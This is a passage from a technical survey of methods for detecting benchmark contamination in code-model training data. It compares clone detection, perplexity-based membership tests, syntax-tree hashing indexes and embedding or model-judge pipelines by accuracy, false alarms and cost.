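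*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on correcting for contamination at test time, defines three levels of contamination. Exact contamination means the training data contains copies of test items, semantic contamination means it contains items with the same meaning, and domain-level contamination means it contains data from roughly the same distribution as the test. For example, training on one random half of a benchmark and testing on the other is domain-level contamination. By this definition, even a benchmark's official training set contaminates its test set, although designers often publish training sets for developers to use.

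*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, argues for a broad view of contamination that includes similar problems as well as copies of test items. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. The guide treats copies as the more severe form of contamination but warns that both forms can raise scores without requiring flexible reasoning.

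The opposing view is that learning common algorithms is simply learning to program. MBPP item 125 asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues list for it is a training item that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, a standard textbook exercise. To solve the benchmark item with the textbook method, a programmer first has to realise that each 0 can count as 1 and each 1 as −1. This is arguably the hard part, and the training item doesn't teach it. Removing every item like this would also remove ordinary programming lessons.

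The boundary is also hard to apply consistently. In the labels for Di and colleagues' test, checking a file name and checking an email address count as shared logic. But keeping only the integers in a list and removing the odd numbers from a list count as unrelated, although both tasks filter a list by a simple condition.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that some duplicates may not come from leaks, since people may have invented similar exercises independently. They also consider the objection that developers may want training to cover all common tasks, in which case solving unfamiliar problems is no longer the only goal. They reply that developers should then say so openly, and that broad coverage may not be equivalent in practice to handling new problems.

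The right definition therefore depends on what a score is supposed to show. If a developer claims only that a model can write simple Python functions, it doesn't matter much that the model was trained on similar ones. If the developer claims that the model can solve problems unlike those in its training data, training on the same algorithms undermines the claim, even if the data contains no copied test items. Copied items are a problem for both claims, because a model can recall the answers without being able to solve other tasks of the same kind.

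Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to the main one, to tell these cases apart without settling the definition. If only the main score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark. In their MBPP experiment, the second benchmark was HumanEval. The HumanEval score fell from 55.3% to 49.2% after training on exact duplicates and rose to 67.0% after training on semantic ones, which suggests that the semantic duplicates taught the model some programming skills useful beyond MBPP. However, the two benchmarks contain similar beginners' tasks, so some of the MBPP duplicates may also have been duplicates of HumanEval items.

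## Clone types as a test of model behaviour when the training data is closed

Researchers could search the Stack and Olmo 3's data because the developers had published both. With most models, outsiders can only study the model itself. They can compare the programs it writes with a benchmark's reference solutions, or measure the probability it assigns to a text and whether small edits change that probability.

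### Looking for clones in a model's output

In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) had five models write 20 programs for each of HumanEval's 164 items. They removed the comments and used NiCad, at its 30% threshold, to look for clones of the reference solutions. They reasoned that a model whose output is a clone of the solution has probably memorised it.

The table shows the share of items with a clone. Each clone column also counts the types in the columns before it. The last column is pass@10, the estimated chance that at least one of ten programs passes the tests. Where the study used two sampling temperatures, the figures are for the higher one, which gives more varied output.

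| Model | Type-1 | Up to Type-2 | Up to Type-3 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 19.5% | 54.9% |
| CodeGen-2.5 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 12.8% | 39.4% |
| StarCoder | 0% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| WizardCoder | 0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 23.6% |
| SantaCoder | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 4.5% |

(The paper prints a second pass@10 figure for two of the models. CodeGen's is 42.3%, and WizardCoder's is 4.5%, apparently copied from SantaCoder's row.)

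Siddiq and colleagues concluded that the training data of GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-2.5 contained HumanEval solutions and that the other three models' data did not. But the number of clones closely follows the number of items each model could solve. A wrong program is less likely to resemble the reference solution, so a weak model produces few clones whatever it was trained on. GPT-3.5 had four times as many items with a clone as StarCoder, but only 1.6 times as many relative to pass@10. Memorisation could also produce this pattern, since a model that has memorised solutions will solve more items, so we can't tell from the clone counts which explanation is right.

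Many of the clones could be coincidences. If each program independently had a 1.1% chance of matching the reference solution by accident, about 20% of items would have at least one match among 20 programs. Programs from one model tend to resemble each other, so the chance per program would have to be somewhat higher to reach 20%, but a higher chance is quite plausible for simple tasks. In a five-line function, the prompt supplies the header and NiCad's threshold allows one line to differ, so only three lines of the model's own code have to match.

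As a partial control, Siddiq and colleagues corrected the spelling, formatting and other faults in the prompts, creating versions that no model could have seen in training. A model that recites solutions should produce fewer clones for these. GPT-3.5 produced more, with Type-3 clones rising from 32 items to 42, while its pass@10 rose from 54.9% to 64.0%. (The paper's text says that the corrected prompts gave fewer clones or the same number, but its table contradicts this.) So the number of clones again rose with accuracy. But the control is weak, because most of the corrections were small and a model that had memorised an item would probably still recognise it.

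### Why StarCoder looked clean

Siddiq and colleagues judged only CodeGen to be contaminated, not StarCoder. But a search of StarCoderData, StarCoder's training set, found perfect matches for 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions. CodeGen-2.5 was also trained on StarCoderData, along with other datasets.

The clash probably arose mainly because StarCoder wrote very few correct programs in this study. It solved 3.5% of the Python items on the first attempt, whereas Riddell and colleagues had measured 30.5% for StarCoderBase, the same model before its extra training on Python. On the Java version of HumanEval, Siddiq and colleagues measured 75.5% for StarCoderBase. A gap that large suggests a fault in how the study prompted the model for Python code or extracted it from the output. With so few working programs, the absence of clones is weak evidence about the training data.

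NiCad also ignored functions shorter than five lines. Three of the five HumanEval matches from StarCoderData that were confirmed on inspection were one-line solutions, so NiCad could not have reported them. Some of the 18.9% were false matches.

Siddiq and colleagues also used a tool from the Stack's developers to check whether the Stack included OpenAI's original HumanEval dataset, and found that it did not. This doesn't rule out copies in other people's repositories. Yang and colleagues found an almost word-for-word copy of one HumanEval item in the Stack.

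WizardCoder is the clearest example of why this test is unsuitable for rewritten copies. It is StarCoder fine-tuned on elaborated versions of the CodeAlpaca samples, and Yang and colleagues had matched 21 HumanEval items in CodeAlpaca. Yet WizardCoder produced clones for only five items. A model that learns a task from a rewritten copy will tend to write the rewritten solution, and if that solution has a different structure, NiCad is unlikely to match it with the reference.

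### How familiar a model finds rewritten code

A membership inference test gives each text a score that should be higher if the model saw the text in training. The simplest score uses perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)).

Low perplexity means the model predicted the text well, so a perplexity-based test uses low values as a sign that the text was in the training data.

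Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, used clone types to test how well such scores work after code is rewritten. The paper is a revised version of the study that supplied the `sum_n` examples. Its dataset, CodeSnitch, has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half come from the Stack and the DeepSeek-Coder models' training corpus. The other half come from GitHub code dated after 1 January 2024, which the eight models in the study are unlikely to have been trained on.

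The study reports results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold varies. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen training function scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two training functions score 5 and 3, and two unseen ones score 4 and 1, the training function scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

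Li and colleagues tested nine methods. The table gives the AUC of three of them for distinguishing rewritten training functions from unchanged unseen ones, using StarCoder2-7B and Python code. The second method subtracts the score given by a smaller model in the same family. The third, ReCaLL, measures how much a function's probability changes when 12 unseen functions come before it.

| Version of the training functions | Perplexity | Smaller model | ReCaLL |
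|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.830 |
| Reformatted | 0.600 | 0.579 | 0.839 |
| Identifiers replaced with synonyms | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.811 |
| Statements replaced, 90% of lines kept | 0.517 | 0.588 | 0.766 |
| Statements replaced, 50% of lines kept | 0.483 | 0.603 | 0.730 |
| Synonyms, then 80% of lines kept | 0.466 | 0.602 | 0.699 |

Renaming, which a tree match ignores, removes about half of perplexity's small advantage over guessing. After combined changes, perplexity does worse than guessing, which means rewritten training functions are less predictable to the model than functions that were not in its training data.

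This does not show that the model no longer retains the code, because automated rewriting produces slightly odd code that is harder to predict whether or not the model was trained on the original. When Li and colleagues rewrote both groups in the same way, the AUC for perplexity stayed between 0.577 and 0.605 after reformatting or renaming, close to its starting level. With combined changes, most methods fell to around 0.55, and ReCaLL fell from 0.786 to 0.711. Some trace of the training therefore seems to survive a rewrite. The smaller-model method is steadier because odd code is harder for both models to predict, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect.

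ReCaLL's high scores may depend more on the date of the code than on membership. The 12 functions it puts before each text come from the same recent code as the unseen group. They share runs of more than three tokens with some of the unseen functions but with none of the training functions. Recent code in the prompt probably makes other recent code easier to predict, whether or not the model has memorised anything. When Li and colleagues compared the training functions with unseen code from late 2025, ReCaLL's average AUC over the eight models fell from 0.786 to 0.679. Perplexity's average AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.629, and reached 0.738 with code from 2026. The training functions were the same each time, so perplexity's improvement must come from the newer code being harder to predict.

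The results for Code Llama raise the same doubt. The model's published documentation does not establish that it trained on either source of CodeSnitch's training functions, yet perplexity separated the two groups better for the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama (0.653) than for any other model. Code Llama may have seen the same code by another route, or the score may simply favour older code.

Even without these doubts, the tests are too weak to judge single items. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen functions, ReCaLL finds 28% of unchanged training functions on average and perplexity finds 11%. For a benchmark of 164 items, ReCaLL would flag about 46 if the model had seen all of them and about 8 if it had seen none. That difference could support a conclusion only about the whole benchmark. Short items are even harder to judge. On StarCoder2-7B, perplexity's AUC was 0.615 for functions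 of 200 to 300 tokens and 0.536 for those of 100 to 200, and the average HumanEval solution is shorter than either, at 54 tokens according to Siddiq and colleagues.

In CodeSnitch, the models trained on original functions, and the researchers then tested them on rewritten ones. With a contaminated benchmark, the order may be reversed, with the model trained on a rewritten copy and the evaluator holding the original. The trace that survived rewriting in CodeSnitch suggests that the model would still show a weak sign of having seen the original if the copy differed only in names or a few statements. Li and colleagues did not test copies that use a new algorithm.

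### Comparing an item with its own variants

Thresholds are hard to set because some code is predictable even if the model has never seen it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, avoid a threshold by comparing each item with variants of itself:

1. Have a language model write ten variants of the item with new function names, variable names and test cases.
2. Compute the perplexity of the original and of each variant.
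3. Flag the item if the original has the lowest perplexity of all.

In one example, the method flags a function that calculates shipping loads because its perplexity is 1.71, lower than that of its variants, which range from 2.03 to 2.76. If a model returns text without probabilities, the evaluator can prompt it with the first part of each version and count the n-grams that its completion shares with the real ending.

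To test the method, Li, Fan and colleagues trained two models further on half of a set of problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises, and held out the other half. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method's F1 score was 0.75 after one pass through the data and 0.90 after five. The text-only version scored 0.53 after one pass, which is little better than guessing.

These scores are probably too favourable. Before training, the researchers removed every problem whose original already had the lowest perplexity of its 11 versions, so the unseen half began with no false alarms. In other benchmarks, an original may have the lowest perplexity only because its names are more natural than the variants' names. Even if all 11 versions were equally natural, the original would have the lowest perplexity by chance in 9% of cases.

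The results for published models suggest that false alarms are common on some benchmarks. The method flags 90.3% of BigCodeBench for CodeLlama-7B, even though Code Llama dates from 2023 and BigCodeBench from 2024. BigCodeBench's tasks use popular libraries, whose users follow strong naming conventions, so renaming probably makes almost any solution less predictable. On MBPP, the method flags only 1.1% to 15.2% across 15 models. MBPP has awkward names such as `get_Min_Squares`, so a variant may well read more naturally than the original. On HumanEval, the method flags 6.7% to 9.8% for the three StarCoder2 models, which is about what chance would give, and 70.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

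The design also limits what *SrDetection* can show about rewritten copies. It tests whether a model prefers the exact original to renamed versions. If the model trained only on a renamed copy, the original has no special advantage, and a variant that happens to use the copy's names may come first. The method is therefore best at finding memorised exact copies, which an n-gram check would catch if the training data were open.

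### Variants made by swapping tree nodes

*AST-PAC* (Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing method, PAC. PAC measures the gap between the tokens a model predicts most and least confidently, then subtracts the average gap for several variants of the text, made by swapping random tokens. In code, random swaps usually produce variants that don't parse, which makes them a poor comparison for a program that does. AST-PAC therefore uses syntax trees to make the variants.

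AST-PAC parses the code and swaps only nodes of the same category, such as two literal values or two variable declarations. The variants are normally valid code but may not do the same thing as the original. In `sum_n`, swapping the first two numbers gives `total = 1` and `i = 0`, so the function returns one more than it should. This change in behaviour doesn't matter for the method, which needs variants that look like ordinary code, but it means the variants are not Type 4 clones.

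The number of swaps depends on how many nodes have a partner to swap with. With *N* such nodes and the usual setting of 0.3, the method makes 0.3 × *N*/2 swaps, rounded down, with a minimum of one. A function with five such nodes gets one swap, so the variant is almost the same as the original. In tests on Java files, AST-PAC improved as files grew larger, while PAC got worse. However, AST-PAC changed small files too little, and typical benchmark solutions would fall in the smallest group, where trees have fewer than 58 nodes.

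Koohestani and colleagues also tested near-duplicates of training files, the part of their study most relevant to edited copies. With ordinary PAC on StarCoder2-7B, the AUC was 0.678 for exact training files and 0.672 for near-duplicates. They conclude that simple refactoring does not erase the trace of training. But their near-duplicates have a MinHash similarity of at least 0.7, so most of their text is unchanged. Measured by 13-grams, the copy of `sum_n` with the `print` line would score 0.58, below that limit, and the renamed copy would score zero. Some near-duplicates may also resemble a training file only because both contain the same licence text. The result shows that light edits leave the trace intact, but MinHash can already detect copies with such edits.

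### Measuring how accuracy falls as the wording changes

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, measure changes in a model's answers instead of its probabilities. For code generation, they paraphrase each task statement at five increasing distances from the original. For tasks that start from code, such as program repair, they randomly rename more and more of the variables. The model answers each version three times, and its sensitivity is the largest drop in average performance from one level to the next. They assume that performance collapses on memorised items but declines gradually on items the model can solve without having memorised them.

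Across eight models and 19 benchmarks, the clearest case was StarCoder on APPS, with a sensitivity of about 0.8. This seems to support the method, because Djiré and colleagues list APPS among the model's training data. But they also list CodeContest, and StarCoder's sensitivity on that benchmark did not stand out in the same way.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also show high sensitivity because it does not know enough to solve the altered version. All the models showed raised sensitivity on MBPP. Its task statements are often one sentence long, so a paraphrase can easily lose a detail that the tests require. *SrDetection* flagged few MBPP items, and it flagged many APPS and HumanEval items for Qwen2.5-Coder, which Djiré and colleagues rank among the least sensitive model families. The two studies used different sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, but their disagreement still suggests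 that at least one method measures something other than memorisation.

Rewritten copies also cause a problem for tests based on edits. Models showed unexpectedly low sensitivity to edits on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers have long suspected of leaking. Djiré and colleagues mostly read this as a sign of real understanding, but they also suggest that a model whose training data contains an item many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it without being able to solve other problems. Copies in varied wording would presumably teach this tolerance even better. A model that has seen ten versions of a task will probably solve an eleventh, so its sensitivity will be low and it won't do clearly better on the original than on the variants.

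Researchers could check this with *SrDetection*'s training set-up. They would continue a model's training on renamed, restructured or reimplemented versions of the items, one kind at a time, and then test whether each method flags the originals. This would measure each method's recall by clone type for copies known to be in the training data.

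## Coverage, false alarms and cost on a whole training corpus

As a routine filter, tree matching would have to run on every document in a corpus, for every benchmark the developer reports. The nearest thing to a trial at that scale comes from Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026), in *SWHForest*, who indexed 52.1 million source files in ten programming languages. The files are a 40% sample of Stack-Edu, an educational subset of a later version of the Stack. For each file, their program:

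1. parses the source with tree-sitter;
2. drops all names and literal values from the tree of each function, method and class;
3. hashes every node's type together with the hashes of its children, working up to the root;
4. stores the 64-bit hash of the root and discards the source text.

The result is an index of 341 million hashes. A developer can hash a benchmark solution the same way and look it up. Two functions match only if their normalised trees are identical, so the index finds Type-1 and Type-2 clones but no near misses. The trees also keep comment nodes, so adding a comment changes the hash.

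### Benchmark solutions in the index

Pennino and colleagues looked up reference solutions in the Python part of the index, which covers 9.5 million files. They found a match for 15 of 164 HumanEval items (9%) and 227 of 496 MBPP items (46%). On inspection, 10 of the 15 HumanEval matches did the same job as the solution, as did 39 of 50 sampled MBPP matches. The others were generic one-liners. If the sample is representative, about 36% of the MBPP items have a match that does the same job.

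Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches for only 20.8% of MBPP in StarCoderData, even though it contains more Python files. Their pipeline ran the tree comparison on only the 500 most similar texts, and the higher figure here may mean that this step excluded many renamed functions. But educational code probably contains more beginners' exercises, which could also raise the figure. For HumanEval, the figure here is lower (9% against their 18.9%), probably because the index holds only complete definitions, while they compared function bodies with any stretch of code.

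Most of the matches with more than one statement had a token similarity below 0.7, so MinHash with that cut-off would have missed them. This is the best evidence so far that tree matching finds solutions in real training data that a standard text method misses. But Pennino and colleagues did not run a 13-gram check on the same matches, and two functions that do the same job may have been written independently.

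### Coverage by kind of benchmark

| Kind of benchmark | What a tree check could compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Function writing (HumanEval, MBPP) | reference solutions | many solutions are very short |
| Programming contests (CodeForces) | accepted solutions, where available | most of the item is prose |
| Repository repair (SWE-bench) | functions changed by the fix | a fix may leave the tree unchanged |
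| Database queries (SQL) | reference queries | different queries share a tree |
| Formal proofs (MiniF2F) | formal statements and proofs | equivalent statements can differ in structure |
| Knowledge tests and word problems (MMLU, GSM8K) | nothing | no program |

Solutions to function-writing tasks almost always parse. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise who wrote a program, only 4 of 3,084 solutions to MBPP tasks failed to parse. Contest problems are less suited to syntax-tree checks, and Spiesberger and colleagues did not run their clone check on CodeForces because the samples were mostly text. Text checks were more useful there, and all the methods combined removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates, compared with 0.57% for MBPP.

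A search for Python trees also finds no copies in other languages. *CIDR* got around this in its 13-gram check by including versions of the benchmark solutions in PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. Those translations account for 850 of the 907 files removed. The same method would work with tree hashes. Each extra solution requires only one more lookup, so a developer could index several correct programs per item, but each would add its own false matches.

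**Repository repair.** A SWE-bench item consists of a real bug report and the repository as it stood at the time, and the reference answer is the fix that the maintainers merged. The fix is a diff, a list of lines to remove and add, so a tree check has to apply it before parsing the functions it changed. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) reports that all but 39 of the 2,294 fixes apply cleanly.

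Developers increasingly train on every version of a repository's files, and Chopra found that a fix survives in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. Deleting the fixed file by its hash removes only one version. Excluding the repository by name leaves copies in forks and in other projects that include its code. An n-gram filter built from the fixes would catch all the versions Chopra counted, because each contains at least 90% of the fix's added lines word for word. A tree check would therefore add little within a project's own history, but it could help with copies elsewhere that have renamed variables.

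Some small fixes, such as replacing `self.width` with `self.height`, leave a function's normalised tree unchanged, so the check flags the faulty version as well as the fixed one. In 23% of the SWE-bench items, the fix adds at most two substantive lines.

SQL queries can be parsed into syntax trees, but unrelated queries can have the same tree once names and values are removed. For example, `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30` then has the same tree as `SELECT title FROM books WHERE price > 20`. A detector that kept the table and column names could tell these apart, but it would miss a query adapted to another database. Pennino and colleagues left SQL out of their index, and no published contamination check seems to compare SQL queries by their trees.

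**Formal proofs.** Tree comparison suits formal proofs better. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and a benchmark item is a theorem for the model to prove. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which presents a family of theorem-proving models, describes a tree check for Lean training data. The developers standardized the variable names in every statement, compared the trees, and discarded any training item that stated the same theorem as a benchmark item. They also stripped names and constants from the proofs and looked for nearly identical sequences of proof steps.

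Renaming the variables in a theorem can't change its meaning, and this check keeps the names of library functions, so a match is much more reliable than one between two short Python functions. The check would still miss a statement with two of its assumptions swapped. An earlier stage hashes the renamed statements, so the tree comparison can add only matches between statements that differ in more than variable names, for instance in notation. The description of the check doesn't include the number of items each stage removed.

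Knowledge tests and word problems contain no program to parse, and they can account for most of the contamination that text checks find. Of the 197,149 matches in *K2-Horizon*, 84.6% came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and about 4% from coding benchmarks. The shares may be different for rewritten copies, which that search couldn't find.

### Code that does not parse cleanly

In Pennino and colleagues' index, Tree-sitter found syntax errors in 1.4% of the Python files and 0.7% of the Java files, but in 9.6% of the C++ files and 12.1% of the C files. Macros, which a compiler expands before it parses the code, cause most of the errors in C and C++.

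When a file contains a syntax error, tree-sitter, whose parsing *Code2Bench* (2025) describes as robust, marks the part it can't interpret and continues. A mistake in one function therefore usually leaves the hashes of the others intact. Python's own parser rejects the whole file. When Pennino and colleagues ran both parsers on 50,000 Python files, at least one of the two rejected 11%. Most of those failures were probably in Python's own parser, since tree-sitter reports so few errors, and code written for Python 2 is a likely cause.

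These figures come from source files, and code in web pages is harder to check. The training data for *Seed-Coder* (2025), for example, includes web documents with code blocks as well as files from GitHub. A filter first has to find the code in these documents, and a tolerant parser is little help because it also produces a tree for English prose, though one full of errors. Some pages show only the body of a function, which won't match an index of complete functions.

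A filter could compare text when code doesn't parse. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) does this for another purpose, to find the most common structure among several programs that a model has written. The method hashes each program's tree after replacing the names, or compares its tokens if the program doesn't parse. In a contamination check, this fallback would find lightly edited fragments but miss many in which the names had been changed.

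### An illustrative false-alarm calculation

Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms in a large corpus. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a corpus contains *N* = 100 million functions, that *c* = 5 of them are copies of a given benchmark item, and that the detector finds all five. Suppose also that any other function has a probability *p* of one in a million of matching the item by accident. The expected number of flagged functions is

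*c* + *p*(*N* − *c*) ≈ 5 + 100 = 105,

and precision is 5/105, or 4.8%. For half of the flagged functions to be copies, *p* would have to fall to one in 20 million.

Some corpora are larger than this. Pennino and colleagues' index has 341 million definitions, and the K2-Horizon team generated 259 million programming tasks for pretraining. Accidental collisions between 64-bit hashes add almost nothing to *p*, since a given hash has about a 2 in 100 billion chance of colliding with any of 341 million others. The false matches are functions that actually have the same normalised tree.

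The number of false matches also varies widely around the average of 100 per item. A solution like `return x + y` might match many thousands of functions, while one with 30 lines might match none. This variation helps explain why 78% of the MBPP matches that Pennino and colleagues checked did the right job, far more than 4.8%. They counted each item once, however many functions it matched. They also accepted any function that did the same job, whether or not it was a copy.

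### Ways to reduce false alarms

The simplest remedy is a minimum tree size, but a low minimum leaves a lot of generic code. Pennino and colleagues found that among definitions with at least 20 nodes, 33.8% in Java, 24.9% in PHP and 4.4% in C have a tree that occurs more than 100 times. Most of these are constructors or short functions that read or set a value. A higher minimum would exclude benchmark items. HumanEval solutions average 54 tokens, so a minimum of 50 tokens would probably remove a large share of them.

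A developer could also ignore any tree that occurs more than, say, 100 times. This targets generic code directly, but it would also exclude a benchmark solution that people had copied 200 times.

For function-writing benchmarks, a program could run each matching function on the item's own tests. The tests would reject the factorial function, which matches `sum_n` when the syntax trees leave out operators. They can't show whether anyone copied a function, and code with missing imports would fail them.

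The remaining matches need review. At 105 flagged functions per item, HumanEval would produce about 17,000, and a person spending a minute on each would need 287 hours. A language model is faster but makes mistakes. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues tested on MBPP accepted 96.5% of reworded tasks and 4.5% of unrelated passages. At those rates, it would keep 4.8 of the 5 copies and 4.5 of the 100 false matches, raising precision from 4.8% to about 52%. Functions with identical trees are probably harder to tell apart than the passages in that test, so the real precision could be lower.

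False alarms make a contamination rate meaningless, but they do less harm when the developer only wants to remove suspect code. Deleting 17,000 functions from a corpus of 100 million removes only 0.017% of the data. However, deleting everything that matches generic solutions could remove a noticeable amount of ordinary code.

### What each method costs

| Method | Data searched | Cost |
|---|---|---|
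| Edit-distance search (Riddell and colleagues) | the Stack's Python files, for MBPP | 520,000 CPU-hours (estimate) |
| Tree hashes (Pennino and colleagues) | 52.1 million files in ten languages | 7.1 hours on 128 cores |
| Embeddings (Spiesberger and colleagues) | 260 GB of text | about two days on eight H100 GPUs |
| Model judge without preselection (Di and colleagues) | 171,654 pairs of tasks | $1,635.90 |
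| Model judge after preselection by embedding (Di and colleagues) | 13,489 pairs of tasks | $128.60 |

Computing the tree hashes took about 909 core-hours, including fetching the files over a network. At the same speed, roughly 2,000 files a second, the 13 million Python files in StarCoderData would take less than two hours on the same machine, or about 230 core-hours. Riddell and colleagues' estimate for their edit-distance search is more than 2,000 times as high, and they considered running the Dolos tree comparison on the whole corpus even less practical.

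An edit-distance search compares each benchmark item with every position in the corpus, so doubling the number of items doubles the time. A hash index needs one pass through the corpus, which would take about six days for a billion files on one 128-core machine. After that, checking a new benchmark takes only a few hundred lookups.

Hashing whole functions takes less compute than edit distance, but it misses lightly edited copies that edit distance would catch. Storing hashes of smaller subtrees, as in Baxter's method, would recover some of them, but it would also match many unrelated functions that contain the same loop.

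Pennino and colleagues built a second index that records which constructs occur in each file, such as an `await` inside a `for` loop. This index could make hand-written patterns like those of Neumüller and colleagues practical on a large corpus, because a search has to fetch and parse only the files with the right constructs. Of 61 test queries, 16 needed no source files, and the others needed a median of 0.53% of the files. The saving was smallest for combinations of common constructs. For example, a search for `print` inside a `for` loop ran only about three times as fast as a full scan. Patterns for beginners' exercises would consist mostly of common constructs like these.

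Embeddings are much more expensive than a tree index. The 260 GB that Spiesberger and colleagues searched was mostly a 1% sample of the pretraining data, so embedding the full data would take roughly 100 times as long, or about 38,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $77,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The tree index would cost about $45 at an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, though it covers only code and a different corpus. A large developer could afford either, but embedding might be too expensive for a university group.

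Di and colleagues paid about one cent for each pair of tasks that GPT-5 judged. At that price, reviewing the 17,000 matches in the HumanEval illustration would cost around $160. Judging every possible pair of a HumanEval item and one of the 100 million functions would cost about $156 million, so a model judge is practical only after a cheaper search has narrowed the candidates.

### A pipeline in stages

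At these prices, a developer could run an n-gram check and tree hashing on the whole corpus, embed the post-training data and perhaps a sample of the pretraining data, and send the uncertain matches to a model judge. The three searches should run independently, because an n-gram check used as a first filter would discard renamed copies before the other two could find them.

**An n-gram check** finds verbatim text of any kind, including task statements and code that doesn't parse. The result depends on the scoring formula. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a training recipe for software-engineering agents, divides the number of shared 13-grams by the number in the benchmark item, so a long training document doesn't lower the score. The copy of `sum_n` with the `print` line scores 11/13, or 0.85, on this measure, compared with 0.58 on Jaccard similarity.

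**Tree hashes** also catch renamed and reformatted copies of solutions, but there is no good measurement of how many such copies a 13-gram check misses. On Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP duplicates, a clone-style check that was not a full tree search removed 0.21%, compared with 0.10% for 13-grams and 0.27% for matching 50-character substrings.

Embedding searches can find reworded tasks with new solutions, which the other two searches miss, but they also flag many unrelated items from the same field. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedding similarity flagged 28% of CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark, in one public post-training set. After a language model checked the matches, 0.6% remained. Di and colleagues report an F1 of 0.58 for an embedding threshold alone, against 0.92 for their full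 pipeline.

A model judge removes most of these false alarms, but it can also reject real copies. Weerawardhena and colleagues examined one dataset that they knew was contaminated because it was built from the tasks of a security benchmark. For one part of that benchmark, exact matching flagged 83.1% of the items, while embedding search followed by a judge flagged only 74.9%. Exact matches on long passages should therefore be removed without using the judge.

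### Who uses a tree stage

In 2026, at least one developer used a tree stage alongside hashing, n-grams and embeddings, but only for Lean (*Pythagoras-Prover*). None of the procedures published in 2025 or 2026 for the code models discussed here includes a tree stage. For SWE-bench, *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) excludes repositories, checks file hashes and 15-grams from the fixes, and measures how similar the bug reports are. It then runs a separate embedding analysis.

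*More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of how well models recover the original names in obfuscated code, used a check closer to tree hashing. It hashed methods after normalising their syntax and compared the hashes with Olmo 3's training data, including Stack-Edu. It could check only Olmo 3 because no other model in the study had open training data.

Some pipelines already parse part of their training code for other reasons. The pipeline for *PrismaCoder* (2026), a model that writes code for charts, web pages and other visual output, parses long plotting scripts into syntax trees to split them into separate figures. Hashing those trees to detect clones would have taken little extra work, but the decontamination step compares only the instructions, using long n-grams.
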